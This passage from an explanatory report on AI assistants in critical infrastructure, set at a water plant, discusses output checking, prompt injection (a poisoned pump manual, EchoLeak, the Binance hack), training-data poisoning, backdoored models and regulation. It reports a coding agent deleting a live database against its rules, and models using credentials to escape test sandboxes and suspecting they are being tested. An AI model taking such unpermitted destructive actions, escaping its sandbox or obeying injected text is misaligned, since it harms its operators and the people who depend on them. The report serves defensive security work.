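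People also make these mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own collection that a trivial program could satisfy, partly because the people who wrote them had left something out. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that manual review had missed. This technique finds contradictions, but it can't detect a specification that is consistent and still states the wrong requirement, such as the rule about cited pages, which let "10 bar" through.

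Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about a system's surroundings among the "most difficult and fault-prone" parts of engineering. A dosing specification, for example, assumes that the river's water quality stays within a certain range. A proof about the software cannot reveal that a new factory upstream has changed the water quality.

Sometimes nobody can write the specification. "List every way this equipment could hurt someone" is a clear instruction to an engineer, but a program could check the answer only if it already had the complete list. A careful description in ordinary language doesn't remove the difficulty. When Claude received structured plain-language specifications in one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, 97.8% of its repairs passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% also passed the audit.

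### Checkers that fail together

Where no exact rule exists, a second model can review the first one's work. Its objections are often easy to verify. In *SWE-Proof*, when the auditing model claimed that a repair was wrong, it had to supply a test, and running the test showed whether the claim was right. An approval can't be verified this way, because the auditor may have missed a fault by checking the wrong things. Ma and colleagues therefore call their model auditors' verdicts on specifications "evidence rather than proof".

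Approval would be worth more if the two models made unrelated mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the arithmetic for any two components that each fail once in 10,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both components fail together once in 100 million uses. But if the second also fails in one of every 100 cases where the first does, they fail together once in a million uses. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence by testing, since joint failures are too rare to count, and no strong reason to expect it, since some situations are hard for every system.

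The available evidence indicates that language models tend to fail together, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. If errors in the radiology study were independent, three models with the average error rate would all be wrong on fewer than 2% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option even less often. The real groups of three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions.

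Cross-checking Lean proofs also relies on separately written programs, but Knight and Leveson's result is much less of a concern there. A proof checker applies a short list of exact rules, so programmers writing separate checkers are less likely to misunderstand the same thing. A false proof would also have to exploit a flaw in every checker. The risk of a shared error is greater when two models review a maintenance procedure, because they have no exact rules to apply and may have learned the same wrong figure from the same web page.

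A second model that sees only the first model's draft can check little more than whether the draft is consistent with itself. The second model is more useful if it works from the manufacturer's drawings without seeing the first answer, as the second engineer described earlier did.

### Tasks that machines can check now

Which check is available depends on the task more than on the model.

| Task | Strongest practical check | What people still have to decide |
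|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what they mean |
| Writing the dosing guard | Formal proof | The permitted range, the rate limit and the fallback dose |
| Calculating a dose | Exact recalculation | Whether the inputs and the formula are right |
| Planning a pump start-up | Simulation | Which faults to simulate, and whether the simulator matches the plant |
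| Changing a large program | Tests, with proofs for the critical parts | What the tests and specifications leave out |
| Copying a limit from a manual | Comparison with the cited page | Whether the page is the original and covers the right pump |
| Listing hazards | None for completeness | Whether anything is missing |

An owner can move some work up the table by asking for it in a different form. A free-text answer about whether the dosing system is safe is almost impossible to check by machine. If the assistant instead lists each component and its power supply, a program can compare every entry with the plant's electrical database and flag any two safety devices that share a supply. This check could have helped the engineer who found the shared supply by opening the cabinet. But if an electrician had rewired the cabinet without updating the database, the program would approve a list that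 matched the outdated records, and someone would have to open the cabinet to find the error.

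## Whether a deployed model can be secured

An attacker can deliberately mislead the assistant, much as an electrician might by accident when they forget to update a wiring database. The attacker can write a document that contains instructions to the model as well as false facts. Developers have made such attacks much harder but have not found a way to rule them out.

### Instructions and data in one stream

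When a technician asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's bulletin, the request is an instruction and the bulletin is data. Before the model processes them, the software joins them into one stream of tokens with markers between the parts, but Rescorla explains that the markers don't reliably prevent confusion between the two. A sentence in the bulletin can therefore affect the output just as the technician's request does, and prompt injection exploits this.

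In Rescorla's example, a person asks a model to rate a research paper from 1 to 10, but the paper's author has added a line asking for a 10. In 2025 a researcher named Lin found hidden requests of this kind in 18 papers on a preprint website. It is unclear whether they influenced any reviews.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) summarises the early history. In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro described attacks that make a model drop its assigned task or reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues (2023) then showed that an attacker doesn't need to talk to the model. They hid text on a web page, and a chatbot that read the page overrode its own rules. At the water plant, anyone who can write something the assistant will later read is therefore a possible attacker, including suppliers, contractors and strangers who send email.

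David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, argues that it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as a version of SQL injection, as many programmers do. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the water company's website has a box where residents type a postcode to see their water quality. If a careless program pastes whatever they type into a database command, someone can type a command instead of a postcode and make the database run it. Such attacks are nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010.

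Programmers can now prevent SQL injection by having the website send the database a fixed command with a blank in it, and send the postcode separately. The database then treats whatever the resident types only as something to look up. A language model has no such separation, because it processes instructions and data alike as text from which to predict the next token. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, therefore thinks it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

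Developers try to add the missing distinction by training models to give priority to the user's instructions, marking outside text as data, and running filters that look for suspicious passages. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but determined attackers have beaten many published filters. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

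Rescorla also doubts that current designs allow a complete defence, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. These are informed judgements about today's models, not proofs. Someone may design a model that separates instructions from data internally, but an owner who installs an assistant now can't rely on a future design.

### A poisoned manual at the water plant

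Suppose the owner has ignored the limits proposed earlier and let the assistant change alarm settings. An attacker who can't reach the plant's network breaks into the website of the company that makes dosing pump 3. The attacker adds a passage to the pump's manual that a person is unlikely to notice. The plant's engineer downloads the new edition, checks the version number, skims the tables and approves it for the document store.

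Nothing happens for three weeks, until a technician asks how to replace a seal on pump 3 and the search retrieves the altered section. The model receives the hidden passage along with the question, and produces both a correct answer about the seal and a request to raise the threshold of the high-pressure alarm. The wrapper program carries out the request because the assistant's account has permission. The technician sees only the answer about the seal, and the log shows an ordinary change by a trusted account.

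Security specialists call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, meaning a trusted program that someone with less access tricks into misusing its authority. Here, the assistant changed the alarm for an attacker who had no power to change it and never stole a password. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who is behind each request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable way to make that check.

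An owner can't list every instruction an attacker might write, but can list what the assistant is able to do. David C suggests assuming that a successful attack gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call. For the water plant, that assumption gives results like these:

| What the assistant can do | What an outsider might do through it |
|---|---|
| Show manual pages to technicians | Put a false pressure limit in front of one |
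| Submit work orders | Send the crew to the wrong pump |
| Read network diagrams and open web pages | Copy the diagrams out of the plant |
| Change alarm settings | Silence a warning before an accident |

The third row is another case of two permissions that are dangerous only together, since an assistant that can't contact anything outside the plant can't send the diagrams out itself.

### How repeated attempts add up

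An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts. If the developer reduces the success rate to one attempt in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to 9.5%. It returns to 63% after 1,000 attempts, and the extra 900 cost almost nothing when each attempt is an email.

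Some developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a model. The rates below are for Anthropic's Claude models. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from a February 2026 system card, and The Decoder reported the rest.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
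| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |

Models have become more resistant to attack. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios that involved using a web browser. By the rule for failure-free tests, though, this shows only that the attack success rate is below about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios are independent. The setting also matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it had to operate software through a screen.

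The rates for Opus 4.6 show that real attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts that attackers would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts, but they needed far more. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. An owner can't tell in advance which kind of scenario the plant resembles. But the formula may also underestimate the attacker's chances, because a real attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt.

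A plant can limit the number of attempts by watching for them. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool requests can be an early sign of one. If the plant blocked a sender after five failures, an attacker with a 1% chance on each attempt would succeed less than 5% of the time. This works less well against a patient attacker, who can buy access to the same model and practise elsewhere, so that the plant sees only the finished attack.

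Newer models do not improve on every test. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had the best result until then on Gray Swan's test but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, finds that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable declines. A buyer therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed after many attempts, in the intended kind of use and with the safeguards the plant will run.

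### The rest of the exposure

Prompt injection, which gets most of the attention, is only one way to compromise an AI system. Rescorla lists five parties whose misbehaviour can compromise one: the company that provides the model, the sources of its training data, its customers, whoever writes the documents it reads, and whoever runs the outside systems it contacts.

If the plant uses a hosted model, it sends the provider every question and every page retrieved to answer it. The provider might misuse this data or lose it in a breach. A court can also order the provider to disclose it, as OpenAI had to do with over 20 million chat logs in litigation with the *New York Times*. The data needn't leave the site if the plant runs a model on its own computers, though a contractor running the model for the plant would still see everything.

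Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone installs it, by publishing material that developers will collect as training data. Rescorla cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 planted examples were enough to corrupt a model. Developers filter what they collect, but they have no independent record of the truth to compare it with. A false operating limit for an obscure pump would be especially hard to catch, because few other pages would contradict it.

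A dishonest developer could train a model to misbehave only in certain circumstances, for example by writing insecure code for one particular customer. The customer can test a downloaded model but can't tell what it was trained to do by reading the billions of numbers it consists of. A customer who found the insecure code might take it for an ordinary mistake, since models make those too. Rescorla concludes that customers need trustworthy developers even when they run the model themselves.

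Outside tools create a similar risk while the assistant is in use. If it checks delivery dates through a supplier's online catalogue, the catalogue's replies become part of the same input as the technician's question, so whoever controls the catalogue can attempt a prompt injection. Software packages are a more familiar route for attack, through both tampered copies of real packages and the invented package names described earlier.

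Stolen credentials are more useful to a thief when they give access to an assistant. A thief with a technician's password could already search the plant's files by hand, but the assistant can list in seconds which documents describe the chlorine controls. Passwords and access keys also should not be stored in the assistant's instructions. According to Rescorla, users have repeatedly persuaded models to reveal their instructions, and the security organisation OWASP advises developers not to treat those instructions as secret.

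The plant also depends on the provider's decisions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocks high-risk security requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and answers them with the older Opus 4.8 instead. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but a specialist testing the plant's own defences may get an answer from a model the plant never evaluated, unless the plant obtains special access. In an extreme case, a malicious provider could send false answers to a single customer, who would have little chance of proving it.

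### Two attacks

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. Researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could obtain confidential company data by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked when Copilot retrieved the email while answering an unrelated question.

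The attack worked because Copilot handled strangers' emails together with internal files, without properly separating them, and its answers could make the employee's software contact outside computers. Several filters were meant to block such an attack, and the researchers got past all of them. They reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both disclosed it in June. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first case of prompt injection that could extract real data from a product in commercial use. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so a criminal who found the flaw first would have had many targets.

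On October 29, 2026, hackers took \$6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US\$6.3 billion attack* describes a campaign that began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered program. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* adds that the engineer wanted the program to install an AI coding tool. Binance replaced the engineer's computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets.

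In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, installed malicious code as part of an "assignment" from a fake employer. On October 20 the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the theft. Binance froze about \$2.85 billion of the assets and is repaying its customers. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

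The AI tool's role in the Binance hack is unclear and easy to overstate. Binance did not say what the tool was or how the hackers used it, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports \$9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the larger figure appears to be in Australian dollars). The hackers may have used prompt injection, or they may have logged in as an employee and asked the tool to do something it was allowed to do. A legal duty to report such incidents in detail might settle questions like this. Ori Segal, a security executive whose comments appear in UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, considers the company's own AI tool the new element. The other parts of the attack, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, needed no language model.

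The engineers were confused deputies too, since the hackers tricked them into running code with their own access. People often fall for such tricks, as advocates of wide use can fairly say. But a passage that works on one copy of a model may work at every plant that uses the same model, whereas people vary and some become suspicious.

Binance also had trouble shutting the hackers out. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and staff had to devise new procedures to cancel the hackers' authorisations. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. A water plant should know beforehand how to cut off the assistant's account and practise doing it.

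### A mistake with too much access

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses, without any attacker being involved. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file, but the command it ran with that token, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database instead.

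Reports differ on the date of the incident, but the evidence points to Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane writes that it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a promotional post of April 23. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also lists April 24. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* gives April 25, which is the date of Crane's post about the incident.

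On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The newer backups were apparently gone too, because they were stored on the same volume as the data. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered everything. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, explains that the deletion had only made the newer backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere.

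Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete databases. He blames Railway for issuing tokens with such broad powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Both companies have reputations to protect, but they agree that the token allowed far more than its purpose required.

Written rules also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, in what he calls a confession. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates an explanation of its past actions the same way it generates any other text. It does show that the rules were in the agent's instructions and failed to stop it. Ruling out an action requires withholding the permission it needs, because an instruction in a prompt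 only makes the action less likely.

Newer models seem much less likely to use credentials they find. Anthropic ran over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That last figure is still more than 50 scenarios, though ordinary work rarely puts a model under such pressure to break out. Mythos 5.2 and the related Fable 5.2 were also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

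Removing the token's permission to delete would have prevented the loss at PocketOS, and would have worked equally well if the request had come from an attacker. Training the model to resist hidden instructions or filtering documents would not have helped, because there were no hidden instructions.

### Least privilege, approval and undoing

Rescorla recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious" and asking what it could do with its permissions. This assumption is a way to set permissions even for a model that nearly always behaves well, just as a bank limits what a new cashier can withdraw without believing that the cashier is a thief.

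Least privilege is the most reliable defence because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. How much it restricts useful work depends on which permissions the owner removes. PocketOS would have lost nothing if its token could only have managed web addresses. Permissions need to limit which actions a token allows as well as where it applies. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but even the narrowest of these might not have been enough. If the addresses belonged to the live service, a token for the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live database.

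Some restrictions make a model less useful. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. At the water plant, the assistant would lose its power to submit work orders as soon as it opened a supplier's email. That restriction is reasonable for email from strangers, but suppliers also wrote most of the manuals, so applying the rule strictly would leave an assistant that finds pages and does little else. The limit proposed earlier is a sensible compromise: the assistant prepares orders and a technician submits them.

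Reserving human approval for actions that are hard to undo saves time, as discussed earlier, but approval protects only against actions that somebody recognises as consequential. In the EchoLeak case, the data would have left as part of an ordinary answer, with nothing for the employee to approve. An approval screen should show the actual command and its target, because the text that corrupted the command may also have corrupted the model's summary of it. Crane adds that the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, and suggests sending a person a text message or email.

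Delay is a less burdensome protection for some actions. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but the route the agent used had no delay. The company has since added one, which means storing unwanted data for two more days. A plant could likewise hold changes to alarm settings for a day, but it couldn't delay an urgent change to the chlorine dose.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

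A different approach lets the assistant read an untrusted document but prevents the document from controlling what the assistant does. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

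Suppose a technician asks the assistant to order the seal that a supplier's bulletin recommends for pump 3. The privileged model, which never receives the bulletin's text, writes a plan to open the bulletin, extract the part number, and prepare an order from the approved supplier. The quarantined model reads the bulletin and returns a part number, which the program labels as coming from an outside document. The program's rules allow data with that label to fill in the part number on an order, but not the delivery address or an alarm setting.

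If the bulletin contains a hidden instruction to raise the alarm threshold, it may well mislead the quarantined model, but the model has no tool to carry it out. The plan has no step for changing an alarm, and the bulletin can't add one. As with the guard for the chlorine dose, this protection comes from ordinary software that engineers can inspect. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents under attack, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections while completing a comparable share of tasks.

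The design may have greater drawbacks at a real plant than on a benchmark. A request like the one for the seal needs at least two model calls as well as the program's checks. Somebody also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate orders. The design suits tasks that the privileged model can plan without reading the document. It doesn't suit a request such as "Read the fault report and do whatever it recommends", because the plan depends on text that the privileged model must not see. The owner would have to count how many of the technicians' requests are like that.

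*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines the design for use in companies, points out that its plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper still argues that CaMeL improves on ordinary sandboxing, because it can check where the contents of a message came from. A sandbox that allows email can't stop a model from sending secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL also works without retraining the model, so a company can add it to a model it rents. A later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which David C also recommends, describes several designs for different situations.

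Microsoft reportedly took a simpler approach after EchoLeak and gave companies options to keep outside messages away from Copilot. Reddy and Gujral accept that this makes Copilot less useful, because it may miss relevant information. That would matter much more to a company that relies on correspondence with customers than to a water plant, whose technicians mostly need manuals.

None of these designs can verify that the information in a document is true. As Rescorla notes of the research paper, separation can stop hidden text from triggering an email, but it can't stop that text from producing a better rating. Similarly, if an attacker changes the pressure limit in the manual for pump 3, the program will correctly label the false figure as the supplier's, and no rule will stop it from reaching the technician.

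## Policy options for constraining use

The owner of the water plant can limit the assistant's tasks, data and permissions without a law requiring it. But an error can also injure technicians or make residents ill, and they have no say in how tight the limits are. Governments, customers, AI companies and insurers can each put pressure on the owner, and the table compares eight ways of doing so.

| Option | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
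|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named use | Anyone working in that field | Starting the use | A regulator, court or military command | Harm too severe to accept at any error rate | A model can still shape the decision through advice |
| Required human decision | The operator | Each important action | An employer, regulator or commander | Actions that nobody intended | The person may lack the time or knowledge to refuse |
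| Approval before deployment | The supplier or operator | Selling or installing a system with a safety role | A regulator, or the supplier checking itself | Systems that nobody has shown to be safe | The model changes after approval |
| Procurement conditions | The supplier | Signing a contract | The buyer | Careless handling of data, unannounced changes | Small buyers have little leverage |
| Limits set by the vendor | The customer | Accepting the vendor's terms | The vendor | Uses the vendor considers unsafe | A powerful customer can refuse them |
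| Liability and insurance | Whoever must pay for the harm | An injury or loss | Courts and insurers | Too little spending on safety | It works only after harm, and insurers can opt out |
| Incident reporting | The developer or operator | An accident or near miss | A regulator, if the duty is legal | The same failure happening elsewhere | Nobody reports an error that nobody noticed |
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Ignorance of good practice | Careless organisations ignore it |

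### Bans on named uses

A ban makes most sense where a single failure would be intolerable, such as in launching nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section sets no penalty for violating this policy. In the same section, Congress also supported using AI in early-warning networks and planning.

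A firmer ban is stuck in Congress. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a draft defence act that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest at the war with Iran. Lawmakers were still disputing unrelated parts of the legislation in early December (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*).

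Even if it passed, the ban would not cover the use of a model to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. A president who picks from a model's list of targets, or responds to a model's false warning of incoming missiles, has still formally made the decision. Any ban that covers only the final decision has this gap, and so does the allied cyber agencies' advice on safety decisions.

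A similar rule for waterworks might prohibit any language model from setting a chlorine dose or an alarm threshold. An inspector could enforce it fairly easily by checking the assistant's account permissions. Our cautious owner wouldn't have to change anything, because the proposed limits already withhold those powers. But the rule wouldn't stop a technician from believing that the limit for pump 3 is 10 bar.

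Bans are harder to apply when a general-purpose system can do the banned thing without being built for it. The EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes a further ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break this rule unintentionally if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and its safeguards are inadequate. Regulators therefore have to judge safeguards case by case, which a ban is supposed to avoid.

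### Required human decisions

Lawmakers can instead allow a model to be involved but require a person to make the final decision. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the AI's recommendation, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). In Ukraine, she said, AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes.

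The Senate draft is more specific than the directive. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and switch to manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. An inspector can test a stop button, and might learn from the records that an officer spent only two seconds on each of 200 approvals, even though nobody can directly observe whether the officer thought before pressing "approve".

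The Pentagon already has a rule of this kind for software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since September 8, 2026 requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and to test it about as rigorously as code written by people. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. This review requirement is sensible because it exempts trivial changes and applies whichever model wrote the code. However, it relies on somebody recognising that a function is critical, which they might not do if, for example, the routine that silences a plant's alarms is in a file called "display settings".

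If the law required an operator at a town's water plant to approve every change in chlorine dose, the town would gain little unless the operator had a separate chlorine reading and time to check it. A better rule would require both, and would also require the plant to test its operators by occasionally sending them incorrect dose requests that couldn't reach the pump and recording how many they rejected.

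### Approval before deployment: the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must assess the system's risks, ensure it keeps logs, provide for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and security. For most infrastructure systems, the supplier checks and declares its own compliance, without needing a licence from a regulator.

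None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI safety components inside certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is August 2, 2028. The delay was mainly due to a lack of technical standards, which spell out how a company can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one of the standards by October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the remaining standards are ready in time.

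The transition rules give private operators an incentive to install high-risk systems early. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that a system already in use before December 2, 2027 stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities don't get this exemption, but they have until August 2030 to comply. A private water company that installed a high-risk system in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting duties that would bind a competitor who installed the same system in January 2028. Suppliers replace language models often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change of design.

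Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as a "safety component" only if it directly protects people or the infrastructure from physical harm. Tools that only inform or optimise don't qualify. The examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest the following treatment for uses at the water plant.

| Use at the water plant | Closest example from the Commission | Likely result |
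|---|---|---|
| Finding pages in manuals | AI-based interaction with a technical guide for network maintenance | Not high-risk |
| Predicting which pump needs repair | Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines, with independent safety systems | Not high-risk |
| Advising an operator during an alarm | Detecting anomalies in an electricity grid, which appears on both lists | Unclear |
| Setting the chlorine dose | Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Probably high-risk |
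| Measuring pressure for the alarm | A pressure sensor in a water monitoring system | High-risk |

The Commission's two electricity grid examples differ mainly in how it describes them. Anomaly detection is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A supplier might therefore change a product's classification by describing it differently.

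In another example, a tool that warns a grid's control room of likely outages is not classified as high-risk, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning doesn't account for outages the tool misses, and operators who rely on it may stop looking for trouble themselves. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, so some of these boundaries may change.

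The duties also apply only if the government has designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same AI pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk in a city's waterworks and unregulated in a small town's. The result in the first row is the most awkward for our plant, because the act would treat an assistant as an information tool even though it can burst a chlorine line by giving the wrong pressure limit.

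### Approval before deployment: the nuclear regulator

American reactors need advance approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agency licenses the plant rather than the AI model, so it reviews AI as part of whatever an applicant or operator proposes. At a workshop in September, its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the agency doesn't have to decide whether AI is good or bad but does need to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail", according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

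This is considerably less restrictive than the AI Now Institute's proposed ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting. The agency was also still working out where its rules might need to change, and it expected to publish a new AI strategy within months.

The NRC has deliberately been slow to adopt AI itself. Its last AI inventory had four entries, compared with nearly 450 at the health department, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), though the agency had grouped many small projects together. Most were pilots. One of the two tools in regular use, SimplifAI, is a chatbot that answers staff questions from the agency's own documents.

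A regulator that uses language models will understand their faults better. But if an applicant's model leaves out a hazard, a reviewer who uses a similar model to check for gaps may miss it too. The regulator could reduce this risk by having reviewers list the hazards they expect before they consult a model.

Approval of any kind has trouble keeping up with software. If a supplier replaces its model every two months and a review takes six, the reviewed version is three versions out of date by the time it is approved. A regulator could avoid this by approving the limits around the model instead. At the water plant, these would be the fixed limit on the dosing pump, the guard program and the list of permissions, none of which changes when the supplier upgrades. Like the limits themselves, this approach controls the assistant's actions better than its advice.

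### Conditions set by the buyer

Large customers can regulate by contract. The Pentagon's software instruction requires an approved AI service to guarantee that it won't use government data to train outside models, and to let officials audit use of the service. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

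For the water plant, the most valuable contract term would be advance notice of any change to the model, so that the engineers can repeat their tests. The contract might require 60 days' notice, with the old version available in the meantime. A supplier has little reason to agree to this for a plant with six technicians. It might agree if forty plants bought together, or if a state government made the term a condition of its grants. Someone would still have to check that the supplier complies.

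Some buyers also restrict models by country of origin. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a provision that became law in December 2025 and bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended also keeping Chinese models with downloadable weights out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their report found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The recommendation is not yet binding.

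The proposal addresses the real danger that a developer can train hidden behaviour into a model. But a model's country of origin does not show how often it invents a pressure limit, and it is a poor guide to where data goes. A Chinese model on an isolated computer at the plant sends nothing to China, while an American model in the cloud sends its provider every question the technicians ask. Under the proposal, an owner who had chosen the Chinese model to keep data on site would have to replace it and repeat the tests. The chairmen warn that removing such models later could take years. If they are right about the danger, this delay is a good reason to settle the rule before many more plants install them.

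### When the vendor sets the limits

AI companies restrict how customers may use their models. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how well these limits hold when a customer rejects them.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from business with the government and its contractors, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*.

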